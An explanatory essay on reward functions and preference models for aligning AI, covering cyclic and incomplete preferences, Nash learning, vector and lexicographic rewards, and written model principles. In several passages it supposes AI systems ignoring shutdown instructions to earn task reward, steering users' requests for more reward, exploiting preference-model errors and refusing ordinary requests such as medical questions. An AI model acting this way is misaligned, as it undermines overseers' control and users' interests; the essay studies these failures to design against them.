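Adding memory doesn't let a reward function express incomplete preferences, in which some outcomes can't be compared. A reward function scores every history, so of any two histories, either one scores higher or they tie. Adding detail to the histories only creates more of them to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of happiness and justice, which may have no common measure. The paper urges researchers to notice which goals rewards exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, though it doesn't recommend abandoning rewards.

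Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. But Sartre's student, who could not rank staying with his mother against joining the Free French, may have a gap in what he values and not only in how he behaves.

A designer could require only that the reward function agree with the comparisons a person does make. Abel and colleagues allow for tasks in which the designer ranks only some policies. Many reward functions may fit that partial ranking, but whichever one she uses will rank the remaining policies too. An assistant trained on it might advise Sartre's student to join the Free French because of a difference in score that reflects nobody's view.

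### Is one reward enough for intelligence?

Silver and his co-authors wrote that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. They also argued that maximising one reward is the general problem and handling several objectives is a special case. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that handling several rewards is the general problem, because a system that can do that can also handle one. They point out that weighted sums miss some good compromises, as with the even policy above, and argue that a system that sees only a combined score can't adapt quickly when the weights change. For example, a household robot trained on the sum of cleanliness and quiet would have no separate record of which actions were noisy, so it would be slow to become quieter if a baby arrived.

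Vamplew and colleagues are right that several rewards can express goals that a single reward can't. But this doesn't refute the claim that a single reward is enough for intelligence, which requires only that some such reward leads to the abilities in question. They accept that one reward is enough for knowledge, imitation and the beginnings of language, though not for the full complexity of human language.

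Their evidence from biology also supports both sides. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which operate on different timescales, but they also say that evolution selected for a single thing, reproductive success. A single criterion can apparently produce intelligent animals, but those animals pursue food and company and need not represent reproduction as a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling's theorem on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed process from the one the reward hypothesis describes.

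Giving up the single reward has drawbacks too. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying a goal. These included logical formulas about what must happen and when, and "reward machines", which add a small memory to a reward function. Several of them could each express a task that the others couldn't. Some very general ones could express everything that those ranked below them could, but the researchers suspected that nobody could train a system on them in practice. They also noted that many methods for learning rewards from people assume a step-by-step reward. A developer who uses one of those methods gets a reward function even if the person's goal doesn't fit that form.

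## How can reward functions be designed without a single stable ranking?

Developers who doubt that people's judgments reflect a single ranking can avoid using one score to rank everything. Some designs predict which response will win each comparison, without scoring responses individually. Others keep a separate score for each value or limit each ranking to one kind of task.

### Preferences that form a circle

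Suppose three raters rank three chatbot replies from best to worst. Ana ranks them A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so a system trained on them learns nothing about these majorities.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes pooled human judgements as routinely intransitive. Cycles also appear when measurements are pooled instead. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters choosing between AI models, and found a majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. However, the search tried up to 20 combinations of three measures per subject and counted the subject if any combination produced a cycle. The result shows that cycles are easy to find, but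 it doesn't show that most comparisons belong to one.

A general preference model takes two replies and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The simplest kind reads both replies together, which gets expensive. Comparing 64 replies takes 2,016 pairs, whereas a reward model needs only 64 scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each reply a position. With two coordinates, *x* and *y*, the rule is:

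score of i over j = xᵢ · yⱼ − yᵢ · xⱼ

The logistic formula then turns this score into a probability. If every reply has a *y* of 1, the score is just xᵢ − xⱼ, as in Bradley-Terry, so replies along this line form a ranking. Spacing replies evenly around a circle produces a cycle. For example, if A, B and C sit 120 degrees apart, 0.89 from the centre, each beats the next with a score of about 0.69, or a probability of two-thirds. In tests on cyclic preferences, this kind of model was almost always right, while Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing.

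Now add a reply D that everyone prefers to the other three. In two dimensions, D can only beat replies less than half a turn ahead of it, and A, B and C surround the centre, so D has nowhere to go. More coordinates solve this case. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle leaves no room for a reply that beats all its members. Their remedy is to add an ordinary score back in:

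score of i over j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + (xᵢ · yⱼ − yᵢ · xⱼ)

D gets a high *r*, and the positions represent the cycle. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this design outperformed both older ones, by 1.23% with one small language model. The gain is modest, perhaps because the test contains few cycles for the extra term to capture.

### Training to win comparisons

Without a score for each reply, a developer needs another goal for training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose looking for the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival:

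π* = the policy π with the highest value of [ minimum over rivals π′ of P(π preferred to π′) ]

P(π preferred to π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a reply drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. The solution guarantees exactly that, and it is a Nash equilibrium: if both sides use it, neither can gain by switching. In the example with three raters:

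| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A or B, equally often | 5/12 | 7/12 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| A, B or C, equally often | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The equilibrium is to give each reply a third of the time. Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures reflect the diversity of people's preferences better than a single winner, and respond more smoothly to small changes. If people like Ana make up 36% of raters and the other two groups 32% each, A gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, and a system that simply maximised the score would always give A. The equilibrium gives A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%.

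The contrast is less sharp in practice, because RLHF also penalises drift from the starting model. When scores are nearly equal, this penalty keeps the replies close to their original mix. The equilibrium also mixes replies only within a cycle of majority preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if majorities form no cycle, some reply wins a majority against every other. The equilibrium then gives that reply every time, even if it wins by only 51% to 49%.

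Nash learning also handles the three replies to Sartre's student, where no set of scores could fit the raters' choices. A general preference model can represent those choices exactly. At equilibrium, the system never gives the reply with the clumsy sentence and may give either of the other two. The result also should not depend on how often the developer collected each comparison, since the model directly predicts the raters' choices for each pair.

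A win rate leaves out how much better one reply is than another. Munos and colleagues point out that maximising the average score and maximising the win rate can favour different systems, even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose one system's replies always score 2, while another's score 0 60% of the time and 10 the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 4 against 2, but people prefer the first system's reply about 53% of the time. Which system is better depends on whether the scores measure anything that matters beyond how reliably people choose one reply over another.

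### What the experiments show so far

During training, the system and an opponent built from its current and starting versions each produce a reply. The preference model compares the two replies, and the result is used as the reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one version from the 2024 experiments beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons of text summaries, as judged by an AI model that has since been superseded.

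Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt a later method, Direct Nash Optimization, and applied it to two small open models. GPT-4o judged the results, adjusted for length:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4o before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 18.4% |

Each run was carried out once, in 2024. GPT-4o also rated the training replies and wrote example answers for the systems to learn from, and AI judges tend to give higher ratings to systems trained on the judges' own output. Leaving out the example answers was one of three changes that each lowered scores by 6 to 10 points, so part of the gain probably came from copying a stronger system.

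The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles. In theory, the method compares each reply with the system's other replies. In the practical version, GPT-4o rates each reply separately, and Tsai and colleagues pair high-rated replies with low-rated ones, then train the system on those pairs using a DPO-style formula. A single set of ratings can't contain a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the practical version also loses the theory's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

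In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) extended Nash learning to image generators and beat earlier preference-based methods. They too replaced the win rates in the theory with a simpler formula for preferred and rejected pairs. These methods may train systems well, but nobody has yet shown that this is because they represent cycles. They also share a weakness with reward models. According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, a system that trains too hard against a general preference model can still exploit the model's errors.

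### Keeping values apart

A cycle needs at least three options. Someone who can't rank even two may be weighing values that have no fixed exchange rate. A vector reward has a separate number for each value. Wang describes a holidaymaker choosing between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose any weight on cost from 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable to her, with the rest on architecture.

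| Option | Cost | Architecture | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Lisbon | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| A+: Lisbon, better hotel deal | 10.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| B: Barcelona | 2 | 10 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Suppose one option ranks above another only if it scores higher under every reasonable weighting of the values. Then A+ ranks above A, but B is unranked against both, as in the small-improvement argument. Lisbon would have to gain more than 3.2 points on each value to rank above Barcelona.

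Wang claims that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify such hard choices, and calls this the Identification Problem. An agent with a single weight does fail to identify them. With a weight of 0.5, it scores A and B equally and A+ higher, so it treats the cities as equally good. With a weight of 0.6, it picks Lisbon by 6.8 to 5.2 and doesn't indicate that another reasonable weight would reverse the result.

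Wang also considers Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This keeps both cities, but it also keeps too many other options. A third city that scored 10.5 for cost and 0 for architecture would remain because it is slightly cheaper than Lisbon, even though Lisbon scores higher overall at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Pareto optimisation would also keep two options that a person considered exactly equal.

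But an optimiser can do better by repeating the calculation. With a weight *w* on cost:

total for A − total for B = 16w − 8

The difference ranges from −3.2 to 3.2, and the change of sign marks the choice as hard. If the options were equally good, the difference would be zero at every weight. So Wang is right about systems that use one set of weights, or none, but not about optimisers in general.

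Wang's own solution is an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option higher, the system prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the system is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard. Wang offers this as a concept and has not built it.

The designer still has to set the ensemble's range of weights. If only weights from 0.55 to 0.7 were reasonable, Lisbon would win at every weight. The designer also can't tell from the numbers whether no single weight is correct for her, as Wang intends, or whether she has a definite weight that the system hasn't learned yet. Asking her more questions would settle the choice only in the second case.

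### Learning from people who can't choose

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how a system might learn several utility functions from choices. They let a simulated person keep more than one option when her two utility functions conflicted, and recovered both from 100 choices.

Forcing her to pick one would hide this structure. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she would then choose using a weight that varies from one question to the next. If the holidaymaker's weight on cost averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks A over B 50% of the time, A+ over B about 62% of the time, and A+ over A every time. An observer who assumes a single utility function would conclude that she makes many mistakes, although she never chooses the worse option when there is no trade-off.

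Whether an assistant should consult a person depends partly on how uncertain it is about what she wants. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an assistant can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let her stop it. If it is certain what she wants and she seems prone to mistakes, consulting her is never the best option, because she might stop something good. In 1,000 simulated cases, an assistant that estimated her utilities without any measure of uncertainty never consulted her.

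Letting her answer "I can't choose" removes the false appearance of error. But if she also makes real mistakes, an assistant without uncertainty still has no reason to ask her. The result applies to assistants that ask only when they expect to do better by asking. A developer could instead require them to get permission for certain actions.

### Who settles a hard choice?

A system that has identified a hard choice still needs a way to settle it. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem, and distinguishes picking an option from resolving the choice, which means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. The system could hand the choice to a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it had a preference.

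Handing the decision to a person suits choices that are rare and slow. It would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which has to choose a path many times a minute. Picking at random is quick and seems fine for choosing a holiday, but not for the choice Sartre's student faced. When choices come in sequence, random picking also needs a safeguard, such as Thornley's rule about options already turned down. Otherwise the system might swap A+ for B and later B for A, which is worse than A+.

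Wang doubts that any current system can revise its objectives as people do, and is unsure whether anyone should build one that can. A system allowed to change its objectives might change them in ways nobody wants, and people may want to keep some trade-offs for themselves. The argument for building one is that only a system that resolves its hard choices could be accountable for them, but Wang admits that most philosophers doubt AI systems can be accountable at all.

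People can also settle the trade-off in advance. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers and reported how each would affect deaths, regional fairness and transport. They left policymakers to choose among the rules that no other rule beat on every measure. A computer can then apply the chosen rule in seconds. The same approach could work for cars, though it turns a hard choice into a fixed weight that will be wrong for some people.

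### Priorities and limits

Sometimes people do have a ranking, but a weighted sum can't express it because one value should always come first. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an instruction to shut down. Suppose a system earns 30 points for each task it completes and a bonus of 100 for shutting down when told to. With three tasks left, it earns more by shutting down (100 points instead of 90), but with four it earns more by ignoring the instruction (120 points). Any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 60, so the reward no longer distinguishes good work from bad.

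A lexicographic utility solves this by comparing options as a dictionary orders words. The system first checks which option obeys the instruction, and compares task points only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of the lower value can outweigh the higher one. They violate continuity but are complete, so they don't help with the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona.

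The drawback of ranking values in strict order is that the smallest difference in the first value outweighs everything else. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a system that put "do not kill" first might refuse to fetch coffee by car. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a shutdown instruction is an easier case because it is clear whether a system has obeyed. That is true when obeying is a yes-or-no matter. But if every action slightly changed the chance that a future instruction would get through, the system would have to put that chance ahead of its work.

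A constraint is less extreme. The designer sets a minimum for one value and maximises another. If the holidaymaker required at least 2.5 for architecture and otherwise wanted the cheapest trip, A would fail and they would choose Barcelona. But A+ would just pass, and they would choose it because it is much cheaper. The half-point improvement didn't settle the weighted comparison, but it reverses the decision here. Constraints therefore suit values on which people really do set strict limits, such as the maximum dose of a drug.

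### Rewards that change with the task

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is adequate in narrow settings where people are willing to trade off one of their values against another, such as buying groceries or checking mathematics homework. A general assistant works in many settings, so a designer might use a reward R(s, c) that depends on the situation *s* and the context *c*, such as the user's request. The system then maximises what matters in each context.

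Trouble starts if the system adds up its rewards across contexts. Suppose good help with a recipe earns 9 and good help with a tax return earns 4, because even well-served taxpayers are rarely delighted. Careless help earns 6 and 1. A user has just received good help with a recipe and has time for one more request:

| Second request | Good help | Careless help |
|---|---|---|
| Tax return | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
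| Another recipe | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 + 6 = 15 |

The user was going to ask about taxes, but the system can get more reward by persuading her to plan another meal, even if it then helps her carelessly. This incentive comes from comparing rewards across the two contexts, even though nothing is wrong with the reward within either one.

Adding 5 points to every tax reward would remove the incentive here. But the designer would have to balance every context in this way, and an unusually difficult tax return would bring the incentive back. The designer could instead build a system that maximises only the reward for the current request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider context-dependent rewards adequate for systems with such limits. However, this system would have no reason to remind the user of a tax deadline next month.

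For systems that do plan across contexts, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose local completeness, adapting Thornley's idea for preventing resistance to shutdown. The system ranks all outcomes that share a sequence of contexts, but doesn't rank outcomes with different sequences against each other. In the table, it prefers 13 to 10 and 18 to 15, but has no preference between the rows. It therefore tries to get the best outcome for whatever the user asks, and gains nothing by changing the request.

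The proposal removes the system's reason to steer the user but doesn't give it a reason to avoid steering her, so it might still change her request by accident. If the system has no preference between the rows, a small penalty for steering won't create one, just as a better hotel deal didn't settle the choice of city. The proposal would also stop the system from valuing good influence, such as teaching her to ask better questions. Finally, someone has to decide where one context ends and another begins. If "household help" counted as a single context, the system would again have an incentive to steer her from taxes to recipes.

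The larger doubt is whether anyone can train such a system. Standard training maximises a single total reward, which ranks every sequence of contexts against every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to engineer incomplete preferences at scale. They cite a training scheme by Thornley and others for the shutdown problem, but warn that it may not work for changes of context.

The table below matches these designs, and some remedies from earlier sections, to the failures they address.

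| Failure of the preference model | Design response | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change with the way of asking | Repeat and reword questions | More data to collect, and no rule for which answer to trust |
| Other options affect the choice | Scores that depend on the menu | No unique value for each option |
| Majorities form a cycle | General preference model with Nash learning | Partly random replies, and no guarantees in practical versions |
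| Some options have no ranking | Separate scores with a range of weights | Someone must set the range and settle hard choices |
| One value always comes first | Lexicographic utility | Tiny differences in the first value outweigh everything else |
| A value has a firm limit | Constraint | Small changes near the limit reverse decisions |
| The goal depends on the past | Memory added to the state | The designer must know what to record |
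| Priorities differ between tasks | Context-dependent reward | An incentive to steer users if rewards add up across tasks |
| The system gains by steering users | No ranking across contexts | No proven training method, and no reason to prefer good influence |

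## Should AI systems be aimed at something other than preferences?

Vector rewards and Nash learning change how a system represents preferences, but the system still aims to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should treat preferences only as evidence. In their view, people form preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms of their society, and an AI system should respect those values, reasons and norms.

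### The reasons behind a preference

Philosophers would call preference a thin concept. Someone who hears "She prefers A to B" learns that she ranks A above B, but not why. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the examples "cruel" and "honest", which convey something about what a person did as well as whether it was good.

Thick concepts such as helpfulness are hard to reduce to features that a reward function could measure. To judge whether an act helped someone, an observer has to work out what that person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to it. Holding a door open helps a man carrying boxes, but not one who is trying to keep the heat in.

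Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages:

1. Evaluate: the person judges the options by each of her values separately.
2. Commensurate: she weighs the values against each other in light of the situation, as far as she can.
3. Decide: she acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps.

Suppose a woman has read a friend's bad novel and can either criticise it or praise it. She gives criticism 9 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and praise 2 for honesty and 9 for kindness. How much weight she puts on honesty depends on the friend's situation:

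| Situation | Weight on honesty | Total for criticism | Total for praise | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is about to send the novel to publishers | 60–80% | 6.6–7.8 | 3.4–4.8 | Criticism first |
| The friend is in hospital | 20–40% | 4.2–5.4 | 6.2–7.6 | Praise first |
| An ordinary evening | 40–60% | 5.4–6.6 | 4.8–6.2 | None |

On the ordinary evening, praise ranks higher at a weight of 40% and criticism ranks higher at 60%, so she has to act without an overall ranking, perhaps by putting off the conversation. An observer who knew only that she had praised the novel in hospital might expect her to praise it again before it went to publishers, but one who knew her reasons would see why she might not.

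However, the reasons are harder to infer than the preference. If she praises the novel, she may care a lot about kindness, or she may think that criticising it would be exceptionally unkind. Many reward functions can already explain the same behaviour, and this model gives the observer more to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions may reveal too little about people's concepts. They suggest that language models could help, because these models have learned from human writing how people use words such as "kind". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the three stages as a description of human decisions but do not test it, and they acknowledge that people often act from habit instead.

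### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, rather than serve everything a person values. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what a user wants, and it doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another. If she faces a choice like the one Sartre's student faced, it gives her information and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm other people.

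They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, although developers describe it as alignment with preferences. A rater who says which of two answers is more truthful is applying a standard, and might enjoy the other answer more. Developers could collect the same comparisons under either description, but would judge the resulting system differently. If raters kept choosing confident falsehoods, a system that learned to produce them would match the raters' preferences but fail as a truthful assistant.

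Most systems serve many people, so someone has to decide whose idea of a good assistant counts. Developers usually pool the raters' comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 result that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every option a voter ranks below it. Developers may have adopted this rule without meaning to. Suppose three raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2, although three of the five raters prefer A to B.

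Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer that the people affected by an AI system agree on its standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers favours allowing it, but the copyright holders could reasonably object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest they might have a veto. When raters judge whether content is harmful, developers could give more weight to the judgments of the people it would harm, who also tend to know more about its effects.

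When real negotiation would be too slow or expensive, developers could use the standards people would probably accept if they negotiated. When people disagree but a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could run its own version. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system can seriously harm people who don't use it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties would at least agree on minimum safety standards in such cases.

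This approach still depends on preferences, because a developer can't predict which standards people would accept without knowing something about what they want. But agreement requires less than adding up utilities. Each party only has to decide whether she can accept a standard, and nobody has to measure a writer's loss against a reader's enjoyment. However, several standards may be acceptable to everyone, and the party that can most easily walk away may get to choose among them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject. Deciding which objections are reasonable requires a moral judgement that can't be based on preferences alone.

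Participation also takes time and organisation. Li warns that it could deepen existing inequalities, because the results depend on how well each society or group can run such discussions. Leaving the standards to developers is also a problem. Li describes a 2024 study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, in which the rules that participants discussed differed from the rules developers had written.

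Wang raises a different objection, that the standards for a role can themselves be incommensurable. Experts might agree that a system for allocating donated livers should save lives and treat regions fairly, but also that no exact weighting of the two is correct. An assistant that only gives advice can meet the standards of its role by telling the user that the choice is hard, but a system that allocates livers must still choose who gets each one.

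### Giving values more structure

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, develop thick concepts into a research programme on "thick models of value". They want both AI systems and institutions, such as companies and markets, to serve what people value. They argue that a user's wish for meaningful connection currently turns into engagement figures for the platform and then into revenue for investors.

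Their main objection to preferences is that a preference can come from anything. A man who puts his career before his relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, but his ranking is the same either way.

Rankings also leave out the reasons behind them, which people could debate, so a disagreement can look like a difference in taste. For example, one group may put free speech first because it helps people find the truth, while another puts limits on harmful speech first because they protect human dignity.

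Edelman and colleagues add that even choosing which comparisons to ask about requires a theory of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to know that asking about keeping a promise under pressure would be revealing. This shows that preference research relies on thick concepts, but it doesn't show that preferences are the wrong target.

Writing values in ordinary language can preserve the reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think it leaves too much open. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas behind the questions. Each could count as helpful, so the instruction doesn't settle which is right. If the developer adds "be safe" after some other failure, the chatbot might start refusing all medical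 questions. People asked to state their values may also offer political slogans, which can show which side they are on without revealing what they care about.

A thick model restricts what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts sentences without dictating what anyone says. Edelman and colleagues describe several possible restrictions. A model might count only things that are part of living well, which would exclude wealth sought only as a means to something else. It might require a norm to come from a community's actual practices, or a value to remain useful across many situations. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might adopt respect for the listener and use it to decide when each should come first.

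Their main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which co-author Oliver Klingefjord and others introduced in 2024. A language model interviewed people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked participants what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, instead of recording whether they were for or against abortion. Some at first wanted to quote the Bible but said, on reflection, that they would look for ways she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph and used it to find the values participants considered wisest.

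Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people would accept the process. It doesn't show that the resulting AI systems would be better, because the process ends before anyone uses the winning values to train or guide one.

The interviews may also have changed what people said. Edelman and colleagues warn that users sometimes accept what a model suggests. The participants who moved from the Bible to mentors may have discovered what they cared about, or the interviewer may have steered them towards something milder. A judgement that one value is wiser than another is still a ranking of two options, so these judgements can also form cycles or leave gaps. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few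 implementations.

### Principles written by developers

Edelman and colleagues class OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, as examples of values written in plain text. Anthropic explained in an early post, *Claude's constitution*, that human feedback had previously determined its models' values implicitly, and that written principles were easier to understand and adjust.

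Both companies have since revised their principles in ways that partly answer the criticism. Anthropic's early constitution was a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. According to Fortune (2026), the version published in January 2026 instead explains why the model should act in certain ways, so that the model can apply those reasons to new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules, which are more transparent, with good judgement, which can adapt to context. In its announcement, Anthropic says its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

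OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that a new section covers how models should use past conversations to understand what people want. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, and style should now depend more on users' preferences. Both companies have therefore written standards for an assistant's role, but preferences still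 help determine what a good assistant does for a particular user.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as mainly principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when values conflict. That is a serious fault if the examples are supposed to settle what the principles mean.

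Neither document is the kind of agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, because the companies make the final decisions. OpenAI writes the Spec, and other developers and users can direct the models only within its limits. The principles also describe how the models should behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

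Adopting written principles doesn't remove comparisons from training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data, and Li explains that developers can train on preferences from people or from language models. A human or AI judge might pick the reply that better follows a principle, and the developer might then fit a reward model to those picks. The judge now considers what the principle requires instead of what someone likes, but the reward model still gives each reply a single score. Wang argues that methods like Constitutional AI therefore don't solve the problem of hard choices, because training still combines the objectives into one score.

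Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that written principles resolve conflicts at all. A system instructed to be helpful and harmless still has to decide which comes first each time the two conflict. A content moderator that protects both free expression and users' safety has to give up some of one for the other. Whoever trains it will settle that trade-off, perhaps without saying how.

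This objection holds for short lists of principles but is weaker against longer documents that explain how to handle conflicts. Explaining the reason for a principle can settle some cases that the principle alone leaves open. For example, if an assistant should be helpful because people need to learn and make their own decisions, that is a reason not to do a student's exam for them. But if a conflict has no correct resolution, a longer explanation won't provide one.

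Spizzirri also argues that AI systems can change what the principles mean. Suppose a developer requires an assistant to get a user's consent before taking important actions. After months of friendly conversation, the user may approve actions she would once have refused, because the assistant has earned her trust. Her approval is consent in one sense, but perhaps not the one the developer intended. Spizzirri objects to principles that stop changing in response to such effects, though he accepts that fixed ones are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise. OpenAI and Anthropic do revise their documents, but they first have to notice that a word such as "consent" has become ambiguous, and a model can affect many users before a revision reaches it.

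### The case for keeping preferences as the target

Preferences have practical advantages over values and norms. Wang expects preference-based methods to remain important because data on behaviour are abundant and the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic. Far more people can choose between two replies than can help write a constitution. These advantages are good reasons to collect preferences, but they don't show that a system should maximise them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the same data as evidence about values and norms.

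A stronger defence of aiming at preferences appeals to people's authority over their own lives. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to draft a letter resigning from a secure job so that she can play poker for a living. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences drafts the letter, while one that aims to serve her deeper values might conclude that she really cares about security and try to delay her. If an assistant is wrong about her preferences, she can correct it by saying what she wants, but this is much harder if it treats what she says as a passing impulse.

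Critics of preferences recognise the danger of paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to respect a user's autonomy, but also say her values can take priority over her immediate requests. A thick model of values that excluded wealth because it is only a means to other things might misread someone who enjoys making money for its own sake. OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism.

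OpenAI says a model may raise things the user has overlooked, but must not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made. If she is about to send an angry email, it can point out that she might regret it. In the poker case, the assistant could ask how long her savings would last and then write the letter. The user still makes the decision, and norms govern how the assistant helps her make it.

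A defender of preferences can also reply that preferences need not be shallow. A person's all-things-considered preference already includes her concern for kindness and honesty, so thick values explain why she has the preference rather than compete with it as a target. But this reply works only if she has formed such a preference, and the system that is supposed to serve it didn't cause it. Sartre's student hadn't formed one, and a woman who has come to love conspiracy videos may have formed hers because of the system. In such cases an assistant needs some other standard.

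Much of the disagreement disappears if preferences determine what a person wants help with, while norms limit how a system may help her and what it may do to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to this division when they separate learning what each user prefers from learning how to assist her. Some conflicts would remain, such as when a novelist asks, after careful thought, for an assistant that always calls her work brilliant. An assistant aimed only at satisfying her considered preferences would agree, while one bound by a strict standard of honesty would refuse, even though the praise might affect only her.
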